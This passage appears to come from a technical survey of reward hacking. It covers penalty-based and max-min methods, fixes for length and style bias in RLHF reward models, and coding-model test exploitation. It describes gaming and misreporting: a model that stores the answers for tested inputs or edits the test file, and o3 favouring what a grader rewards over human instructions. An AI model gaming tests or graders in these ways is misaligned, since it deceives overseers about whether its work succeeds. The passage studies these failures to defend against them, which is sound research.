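With a perfect proxy, $r = 1$ and the penalty disappears. The right side of the theorem is 0 for the reference policy, so an ideal optimizer could never hack the reward. It might fail to improve on the reference policy, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where no policy can raise the right side above 0 even though a better policy exists.

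### Occupancy-regularized policy optimization

The occupancy measures cannot be calculated exactly in a simulator with continuous states. Laidlaw and colleagues propose an algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), that estimates their ratio with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of $\mu_\pi / \mu_{\text{ref}}$. ORPO uses this output to lower the reward for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, then updates the policy with PPO, and repeats both steps.

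The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The last column comes from a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
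| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its reward. Penalties on actions prevented the worst reward hacking, but in the epidemic and blood-sugar tasks they produced policies no better than the reference policy. Penalties on occupancy produced policies better than the reference in all four tasks. The choice between occupancy and actions mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. When the researchers compared only the states visited, not the actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the epidemic task (−10.24 against −10.68).

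Chatbot training usually treats a whole response as one action, with no later states. Penalizing actions is then equivalent to penalizing occupancy, so the remaining comparison is between KL and chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, the best KL penalty 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. A language model also compared the responses with the reference policy's. The median win rates were close, at 51.5% for KL and 52.8% for chi-squared, but one of the five KL runs hacked the reward and won only 12% of comparisons. The lowest win rate with chi-squared was 52%.

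These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose using the true reward. An engineer without the true reward could not do this, and a poorly chosen strength can do much worse. On the traffic task, a chi-squared occupancy penalty at a quarter of the best strength scored −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty.

The penalty strength given by the theorem is only a rough guide. In the traffic, blood-sugar and tomato tasks, the best value of $\lambda$ was a fifth of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the value the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.98. With a penalty five times as strong, the trained policy scored −113.3 in the blood-sugar task, well below the reference policy. An ideal optimizer would at worst have kept the reference policy, so the algorithm's approximations probably caused the low score.

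There may also be no penalty of the right strength. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and an "oracle" trained on the true reward in small grid worlds. It looked for a penalty weight at which an ORPO-like objective would rank the oracle first. It found one in anywhere from none to all of ten training runs, depending on the grid world and how the researchers derived the policies.

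For example, suppose the safe, oracle and hacking policies score 0, 1 and 3 on the proxy, and the oracle and hacking policies are at distances 1 and 2 from the safe one. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times distance, the oracle scores $1 - \lambda$ and the hacking policy scores $3 - 2\lambda$. The oracle beats the safe policy only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 2, so any penalty strong enough to suppress the hack also suppresses the improvement.

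### Training against the worst correlated reward

ORPO uses one proxy reward and limits how far the policy may move. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward that could be the true one. They apply max-min training, as in the driving tasks, but to an uncertain reward rather than an uncertain environment. An imagined adversary picks the worst of the possible rewards for the current policy, and the policy is trained to do as well as it can under that choice.

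The set contains every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. To make rewards comparable, Liu and colleagues fix the mean and standard deviation of each one under that policy. Setting these to 0 and 1 does not change which policy is best. Let $Z$ be the proxy after the same scaling. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi \min_R\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R].$$

The difficulty is that this average runs over the new policy's behaviour, while the limits on $R$ refer to the reference policy's. A change of measure puts both on the same footing. Let $L = \mu_\pi / \mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of the occupancy measures. If the new policy does something three times as often as the reference policy, $L$ is 3 there. Weighting each reward by $L$ converts one average into the other:

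$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L R].$$

Liu and colleagues find the adversary's reward with Lagrange multipliers and confirm it with a geometric argument, which is easier to follow. Any reward in the set can be split into a part that follows the proxy and a part that does not:

$$R = rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $Z$ under the reference policy. The adversary can change only $N$. Since $g$ is the new policy's average of $Z$, the return becomes

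$$r g + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L N].$$

To make the last term as low as possible, the adversary gives $N$ low values where $L$ is high. It cannot use all the variation in $L$, because $N$ must have mean 0 and must not follow the proxy. Removing the average of $L$, which is 1, and the part that follows the proxy, which is $gZ$, leaves $L - 1 - gZ$. The variance of this remainder is $\chi^2 - g^2$. The worst choice points in exactly the opposite direction:

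$$N^* = -\frac{L - 1 - gZ}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}}.$$

Substituting it gives an average of $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$ for $L N^*$, so the adversary drops out of the problem. The policy only has to maximize

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

This objective resembles ORPO's, but it subtracts $g^2$ to avoid penalizing the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy gain already accounts for. It also gives the penalty a different weight relative to the proxy gain, $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ instead of ORPO's $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. These weights are similar at $r = 0.9$ (0.48 and 0.44), but at $r = 0.4$ they are 2.29 and 0.92, so the new method gives the penalty much more weight than ORPO does when the proxy is weak.

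### The guarantee in numbers

A simplified version of the on-ramp, with only three possible traffic situations, shows what the adversary does. The new policy keeps the highway fast by always making the ramp cars wait.

| Situation | Reference share | New share | Proxy $Z$ | Worst reward, $r = 0.4$ | Worst reward, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
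| Fast traffic, ramp cars merge | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 2.23 | 1.77 |
| Fast traffic, ramp cars wait | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | −0.52 | 0.46 |

The proxy gain is 1, because the reference policy averages 0 and the new policy always gets 1. The ratio $L$ is 3 in the last row and 0 elsewhere, so the chi-squared divergence is $3^2 \times 1/3 - 1 = 2$. The worst reward differs between the two kinds of fast traffic, although the proxy does not, and it is high for the kind that the new policy abandoned.

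With these values, the formula becomes $r - \sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is a lower limit on the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. At $r = 0.4$ the limit is −0.52, so the new policy may be worse than the reference. At $r = 0.9$ it is 0.46, so the new policy must be better for any true reward in the set. The limit crosses zero at $r = 0.71$.

The ORPO theorem gives limits of −0.74 and 0.43 for the same policy. These are lower because they are not exact, but they also cross zero at 0.71. This is no accident. Both limits are positive exactly when

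$$g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

For any policy and any $r$, the two theorems therefore agree on whether that policy is certain to beat the reference policy. The newer theorem improves the estimate of how much a policy might gain or lose. The two methods can still train different policies because they maximize different quantities.

Staying closer to the reference policy does not make a negative limit positive. If engineers flip a fair coin before each run to choose between the new policy and the reference policy, both $g$ and the square root of the divergence halve, so the limit at $r = 0.4$ rises only from −0.52 to −0.26. To do better, the policy has to change in a different direction, for example by keeping traffic fast while letting some cars merge.

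### How the two methods compare

Liu and colleagues suspected that ORPO's discriminator was undertrained because it received only a few updates per round. They therefore mainly compared the original ORPO, ORPO with the longer discriminator training used in their max-min method, and the max-min method itself. All three used only the proxy reward for training. The true rewards below are on the simulators' original scales, and the worst cases are on the normalized scale. The traffic figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because the reference policy's score also differs.

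| Method | Traffic: true | Traffic: worst | Epidemic: true | Epidemic: worst | Blood sugar: true (thousands) | Blood sugar: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | 0 | −79.7 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −13,500 | −11.06 | −4,460,000 | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

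The max-min policies had by far the best worst-case returns among the trained policies, but results on the true reward were mixed. ORPO did best on the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks. In the epidemic task, it ended slightly below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition, while max-min improved on the reference. The comparison on true reward somewhat favours ORPO, because its penalty strength was chosen using that reward. Liu and colleagues chose $r$ for their own method by the worst-case return, which can be computed without access to the true reward.

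Longer discriminator training accounts for some of the gain in robustness. On the traffic task, it cut the share of time that ORPO spent on behaviour absent from the reference policy from 0.038% to 0.018%, while the max-min policy spent none. But longer training lowered the true reward on the traffic and tomato tasks and raised it on the other two. A more accurate estimate of the occupancy ratio brings the penalty closer to the theory, which can also discourage beneficial departures from the reference policy.

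Every reward in the set has mean 0 under the reference policy, so that policy's worst case is 0, as the first row of the table shows. All the trained policies in the table, including the max-min ones, have a worst case below 0, so the reference policy does better on the objective that Liu and colleagues set out to maximize. Their policies did earn more true reward, but the evidence for that improvement comes from the test on the true reward, because the theorem does not guarantee it.

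The enormous negative values arise because the adversary can assign any reward to any state-action pair, subject only to constraints on three averages under the reference policy. A pair that the reference policy almost never visits hardly affects those averages, so the adversary can give it an extremely low reward. A policy that visits such a pair even occasionally has a very low worst-case value, whether or not the behaviour is harmful.

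### Rewards built from known features

One way to restrain the adversary is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, with no negative weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights. In the traffic task, the features of the proxy are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can give acceleration far more weight than the designers did, but it cannot add a huge penalty for one rare situation.

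Liu and colleagues call this variant linear max-min. Its policies were the only ones with positive worst-case scores over such rewards, at 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic task. The general max-min policies scored −0.06 and −1.11, and the original ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41. The linear variant also earned more true reward than the general one, at −675 versus −750 on traffic and −9.90 versus −11.01 in the epidemic task.

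These worst cases are based on the assumption that the designers listed the right features, which was false in both tasks. The true traffic reward uses commute time instead of speed, and the true epidemic reward includes political cost. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the true features, the linear variant's worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12 on traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the epidemic task. The general method's scores did not change, so it now had the better worst case on traffic, but the linear variant's was still better in the epidemic task.

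The variant is also meant to let designers see which features a policy might exploit by reading the adversary's weights, but the results so far are hard to interpret. During training on the traffic task, the largest weight was usually on acceleration, and the weight on the distance between cars settled near zero. But in the final evaluation, the distance between cars had the largest weight for every method except the original ORPO, for which the weight on speed was slightly larger. In the epidemic task, the weights kept fluctuating throughout training.

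Some tasks do not suit this approach. The blood-sugar simulator offers many health measures, and choosing a sensible combination requires medical knowledge. The tomato reward does not break down naturally into features.

### Choosing the correlation

Both methods need a value for $r$, but measuring it requires the true reward, which the engineers do not have. Overestimating $r$ is dangerous because the set may then exclude the true reward. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues trained policies with different values of $r$ and evaluated them all against rewards with a correlation of 0.3. The policy trained with $r = 0.3$ had a worst case of −268, while the one trained with $r = 0.9$ had a worst case of about −95,000.

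Training with a very low correlation can make the policy too cautious. On the tomato task, training with 0.4 gave better results than training with 0.1 when the test correlation was 0.7 or 0.9, but slightly worse results when it was lower. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown. They also considered training on many sampled rewards instead of the single worst one. This might be less pessimistic, but nobody has an efficient way to sample rewards with a fixed correlation in a large environment.

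### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Even the correct $r$ would not help with behaviour outside the reference policy's range. The older warehouse robot scans each parcel once, so the correlation between its beeps and deliveries is no evidence about a second scan of the same parcel. Both theorems apply only to policies that avoid such behaviour entirely. In practice, the discriminator has to detect this behaviour and may miss rare cases. In the epidemic and blood-sugar tasks it detected no unfamiliar behaviour by any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed some.

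Pan and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness in detectors that flag a policy when its actions differ too much from those of a trusted one. For the on-ramp policies trained on average speed, two of the three detectors did little better than guessing, and the third did poorly on a different traffic proxy.

The restriction to familiar behaviour also rules out some improvements. If managing an epidemic better requires a measure that the reference policy never takes, neither theorem guarantees the improvement, and a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking will tend to prevent that measure too. The reference policy therefore has to be varied as well as acceptable. For the epidemic task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used during the pandemic.

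## Language-model reward models that favour length and style

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits the harm a flawed reward model can do but does not correct the flaw. Several research groups have tried to repair the reward model itself, mostly for chatbots.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model that responds to a user's prompt. As in the robot tasks, a reward model learns from people's comparisons, here between two responses to the same prompt. Engineers then use its scores in one of several ways. PPO and its relative GRPO make high-scoring responses more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward model can pick the best and worst of several responses, and training makes the policy favour the best over the worst. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with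 the highest score, without training the policy.

### Length, formatting and agreement

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and found that the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of them. A program that always picked the longer response would agree with most of the labels. Some preference for length is reasonable, since a detailed answer can be more helpful, but reward models favour length more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured the longer version of a response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

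The benchmark RM-Bench tests how style affects reward models by varying which of two responses has the more attractive length and formatting, such as headings and bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's top-ranked reward model chose correctly 89.0% of the time when style favoured the better response and 74.7% when the styles matched. When style favoured the worse response, accuracy fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test varies length and formatting together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

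Evidence about agreement with the user, known as sycophancy, is less direct. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. They also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all the posters to be at fault, but 39% of the responses endorsed what the poster did. These responses came from finished models, so reward models may be only part of the cause.

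### The causal graph

Recent papers explain these failures with similar causal graphs. An answer $A$ to a question $Q$ has causal attributes $C$, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes $S$, such as length and layout. Both shape the answer, but only the first should affect the true reward $R^*$:

$$C \rightarrow A \leftarrow S, \qquad (Q, C) \rightarrow R^*.$$

Once the question and the causal attributes are fixed, an answer's style should not affect its reward. In the training data, however, $C$ and $S$ often vary together. For example, a careful writer may produce answers that are both more accurate and longer. A reward model can therefore learn an extra arrow from $S$ to its predicted reward. Liu and colleagues prove that if $C$ and $S$ are perfectly correlated, it is impossible to tell from ordinary preference data whether that arrow belongs there, which is the same problem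 the warehouse robot had with the blue shelf.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), treats as spurious any feature that affects preference independently of the prompt. For each prompt, it adds four responses from two other randomly picked prompts to the chosen and rejected responses. These six responses form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs contain only one response written for the prompt, and that response is labelled the winner. The other six pairs contain only responses to other prompts and are labelled ties.

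Suppose bold type appears mostly in the chosen responses of the original pairs. In the new pairs, a response full of bold type loses to a plain one that addresses the prompt, so bold type becomes a worse predictor of which response is chosen.

Many of the new pairs are so easy that the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original data gave 2.4 million examples. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. It rose most on difficult chat prompts, from 51.54% to 65.57%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.58% to 90.62%.

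They also used each reward model to train a policy with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. A policy trained with a reward model from ODIN, an earlier method that separates out only length, had an adjusted win rate of 48.29%, so much of the improvement may come from correcting length alone.

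### Changing one attribute at a time

A borrowed answer differs from the original in almost every way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to change one attribute at a time. In its method, Crome, the language model first lists the causal attributes that matter for a question. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these attributes, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Other pairs are labelled as ties to teach the reward model what to ignore.

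Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases, and there are three answers:

- **A:** "The Sun lights half of the Moon, and we see a changing share of that half as the Moon orbits Earth."
- **B, less accurate:** "Earth's shadow covers a changing share of the Moon as the Moon orbits Earth."
- **C, different style:** the same explanation as A, in bullet points with bold type.

| Pair | Question shown | Label |
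|---|---|---|
| A and B | Why does the Moon have phases? | A wins |
| A and C | Why does the Moon have phases? | Tie |
| A and B | How long should I boil an egg? | Tie |

Srivastava and colleagues tested a variant that uses style-only pairs like the one in the second row. Their main version uses pairs like the one in the third row, because rewriting an answer's style can accidentally change its content. Neither answer in the third row helps with boiling an egg, so the differences between them should not matter.

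For a tie, the loss depends on the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0, B 1.5 and C 2.8. It then assigns only a 62% probability to A beating B, so training widens that gap. The tie between A and C has a loss of 0.77, so training brings their scores closer together.

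Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or has low confidence. They tested pairwise models, which take both answers as input together, with Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model. Crome reached 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 81.22% for a plain reward model and 82.54% for RRM. Among models that score each answer separately, Crome reached 85.46%, the plain model 79.14% and RRM 83.46%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which alters test examples without changing their meaning.

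The 2025 paper tested the reward model on best-of-N selection but did not train a policy. With 32 responses to choose from, the response Crome selected beat the plain reward model's selection in 44.79% of comparisons and lost in 21.88%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Lamparth and colleagues report that a later version trained policies with three rounds of DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 59.9% with Crome and 52.4% with the plain reward model.

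### Splitting the internal representation

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leaves the data alone. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, and an encoder splits this into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$. The component that predicts the reward receives only $z^c$. A second component, the adversary, tries to predict people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to make this impossible. Training the encoder minimizes

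$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K + \lambda_2 \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 - \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, and $K$ limits how much information the two parts can hold. The third term requires that $h$ can be reconstructed from the two parts together, so the encoder cannot discard everything unrelated to reward. The last term is the adversary's loss, which the encoder is trained to increase.

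CausalRM raised accuracy on dialogue comparisons from a plain reward model's 70.6% to 72.3%, and from 59.7% to 62.3% on datasets unlike the training data. The corresponding increases on mathematics were from 67.9% to 70.1% and from 83.0% to 85.6%. The researchers also used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. On the familiar mathematics benchmarks, the CausalRM policy gave correct final answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the plain model's policy. In dialogue, its responses won 54.8% of comparisons with the plain model's policy and lost 12.1%.

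InfoRM, one of the rival methods, shows why it matters to test a reward model by training a policy on it. Its reward model was 66.1% accurate on familiar mathematics problems, only 1.8 points below the plain one. But the policy trained on it solved just 48.0% of those problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

It is less clear why CausalRM's causal part would exclude spurious features. If longer responses usually win, length helps to predict preferences, so the adversary pushes it out of $z^{nc}$, and keeping it in $z^c$ lowers the preference loss. Only the limit on information counteracts this, by discouraging the model from keeping weakly useful features.

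CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a strong spurious feature. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. A model that chose the response with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right on 80% of training pairs. At test time, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of response. Compared with training and testing without the phrase, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for the plain model but only 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. The objective alone does not explain why CausalRM relied so little on such a useful predictor.

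### Recovering the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the intention behind the prompt as the causal factor. For their method, CARP, they assume that a response combines this intention with unrelated features such as length or tone. If so, a good response should contain enough information to infer the prompt.

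The researchers first train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of a prompt from a response to it, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses share the prompt's intention but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on what they have in common. Its prediction error $s$ is low when a response fits its prompt. In tests, an original response had a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time.

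The reward model then trains on ordinary preferences with a modified probability that the chosen response $c$ beats the rejected response $r$:

$$\sigma\big((\hat{r}_c - \hat{r}_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

Suppose the total inside the outer brackets must be 1 to fit the preference data, and $k$ times the error is 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one. The second term is then −0.4, so the reward model has to learn a gap of 1.4 instead of 1. In effect, this subtracts $ks$ from the reward a plain model would learn, which penalizes responses that do not fit the prompt.

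On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 83.22% to 86.83%, slightly above the 85.93% that Lu and colleagues got with their own version of RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.51% and CARP 74.54%. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy. In best-of-8 selection, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 48.31% to 49.94%.

They also compared longer and shorter rewrites with the same content. The plain reward model favoured one length in about three-quarters of pairs, while CARP's preferences were split almost evenly.

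The table summarizes the main comparisons. The training data and sometimes the tests differ between rows, so accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Test | Plain reward model | Repaired reward model | Effect on a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | RewardBench | 80.61% | 84.15% | Trained with DPO |
| Crome | RewardBench | 81.22% | 87.84% | Best-of-N, later DPO |
| CausalRM | Familiar dialogue data | 70.6% | 72.3% | Trained with PPO |
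| CARP | RewardBench | 83.22% | 86.83% | Best-of-8 only |

### Deciding which attributes are causal

All of these methods must separate causal attributes from spurious ones, and relevance to the prompt is an unreliable way to do so when the prompt is dangerous. If a user asks how to make a weapon, the right response is a refusal, which CARP's decoder may treat as off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off the correction for the most extreme 7% or so of training pairs, but the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety comparisons still fell from 89.73% to 88.24%.

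In the same comparison, RRM's accuracy on safety was only 80.95%, possibly because of its rule that a response to the current prompt ranks above a response to a different prompt. This rule ranks harmful instructions written for a dangerous prompt above a refusal written for another prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that even rejected responses are acceptable answers to their own prompts, which is least plausible for safety data. In their own experiments, however, RRM improved safety accuracy from 78.54% to 83.90%.

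Crome leaves the decision to a language model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 87.84% to 85.15%, still above RRM's. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, although both models might overlook the same attributes.

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text may also change others. In an example from *RATE* (2024), the model rewrote a text so that it no longer started with a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When the model rewrote this version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowered the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling, shows no effect. Crome partly protects against such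 side effects by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question and treating them as a tie.

Some attributes, such as length, are also part of the reason people prefer a response. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

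*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can in theory recover the non-spurious factors without measurements of the spurious ones. The proof assumes a particular model of how these factors generate text.

### Features nobody listed

Researchers who search without a preset list of features keep finding new spurious ones. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of 17 candidate features in Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model. The reward model favoured ten that a strong language model judged to make responses worse, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six possible biases in another reward model, including preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. *HARVE* (2026) tested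 eight reward models on 13 patterns of reward hacking and found severe failures on some patterns. Its analysis suggests that isolated surface features do not fully explain these failures.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that neutral pairs can deal with such features without anyone naming them. If neither answer addresses the question, every difference between them is irrelevant, so a tie label teaches the reward model not to score any of them. Crome's results on reWordBench support this, since its training data did not deliberately include the changes that reWordBench tests. Every version of Crome with neutral pairs also did better than the version without them.

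But a neutral pair can only teach the model to ignore features that vary in the training answers. If none of them contains triple spaces, no tie label applies to triple spaces. The model may also learn to ignore style only when both answers are irrelevant. For example, let $g$ be 1 for an answer that addresses the question and 0 for one that does not, and suppose the reward model learns

$$\hat{r} = g \times (\text{quality} + 0.1 \times \text{number of bullet points}),$$

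where quality is always positive. Two irrelevant answers both score 0, and a relevant answer always beats an irrelevant one. This reward fits every label that RRM adds, but it still gives a relevant answer extra credit for bullet points.

Removing the ties from RRM made little difference to the trained policy. Its length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.49% to 51.73%, while its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of RRM's benefit therefore seems to come from the pairs in which a relevant response beats an irrelevant one.

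*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied RRM's procedure to five existing reward models and tested them on human preferences that conflict with style. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.6%, still below chance, so much of the bias remained. The paper's own method reduces the weight that a reward model's final layer gives to a preset list of attributes. It did better on known biases, reaching about 51%, but someone has to define the attributes first.

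### Biases that move elsewhere

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token in its responses. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed accuracy and confidence little.

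One likely reason is that reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages qualifications because they make an answer longer. Sycophancy did not change significantly, but it was already common before training.

Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same repair, with the same test score, can succeed when training starts from one policy but shift the policy towards a different bias and lower the true reward when training starts from another. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every response in the set.

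In one experiment, an existing length correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but raised it from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so testing a correction across all prompts can be misleading. For two of the five reward models, the selected responses were worse with the correction than without it.

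Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting with the repaired reward, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. In the trained policies, the RRM paper tracked only length as a possible bias, and the later Crome study measured length but not confidence or sycophancy.

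## Language models that exploit the tests in coding tasks

Some tasks need no learned reward model because a program can check the answer, and coding is the main example. A language model receives a written specification, writes a program and earns reward if the program passes a set of tests. Tests don't favour long or confident answers, but they check only part of what the specification requires, so they are still a proxy reward.

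### Rewards from tests

For a task $x$ and a program $y$, the reward is usually

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test for } x, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests check 2, 7, 9 and 15. A program that looks for divisors passes, but so does one that only stores the answers for these four numbers and is useless for any other. If the model can edit the test file, it may be able to pass without writing a working program at all.

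In most training problems, passing the tests goes with solving the task, because a correct program is the usual way to pass. The exceptions are tasks where the tests contain mistakes, check too little or leave the answers within reach. A small number of these can matter a great deal. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then reinforces each attempt according to

$$\frac{\text{its reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

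Suppose that 3 of 16 attempts pass with a correct program, one passes through an exploit and 12 fail. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt, including the exploit, gets a value of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.7. On a harder task, the exploit may be the only one of the 16 attempts that passes. Its value is then 0.94 / 0.24 = 3.9, and training reinforces only the exploit.

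Some evidence suggests that training pushes models to favour what the grader rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. When human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. The review also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning was associated with higher rates of exploitation. Some models that did not exploit the standard tasks exploited harder variants.

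### Tests that contradict the specification

A high score on an ordinary coding benchmark can come from meeting the specification or from exploiting the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes the two by altering the tests so that they contradict the specification. A program that meets the specification now fails, so any pass indicates that the model exploited the tests. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly separates two goals that normally lead to the same score.

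The benchmark alters tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value, for example by requiring a count of 3 when the correct count is 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different answer, so a function that always returns the same output for the same input cannot pass both.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to make both one-off and conflicting changes to the tests for 103 hard single-function problems and 349 repairs to real software projects, which may involve several files. For the software repairs, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the known correct repair and the unrepaired code, and discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that failed. They could not run this check on the single-function problems, which came without standard solutions.

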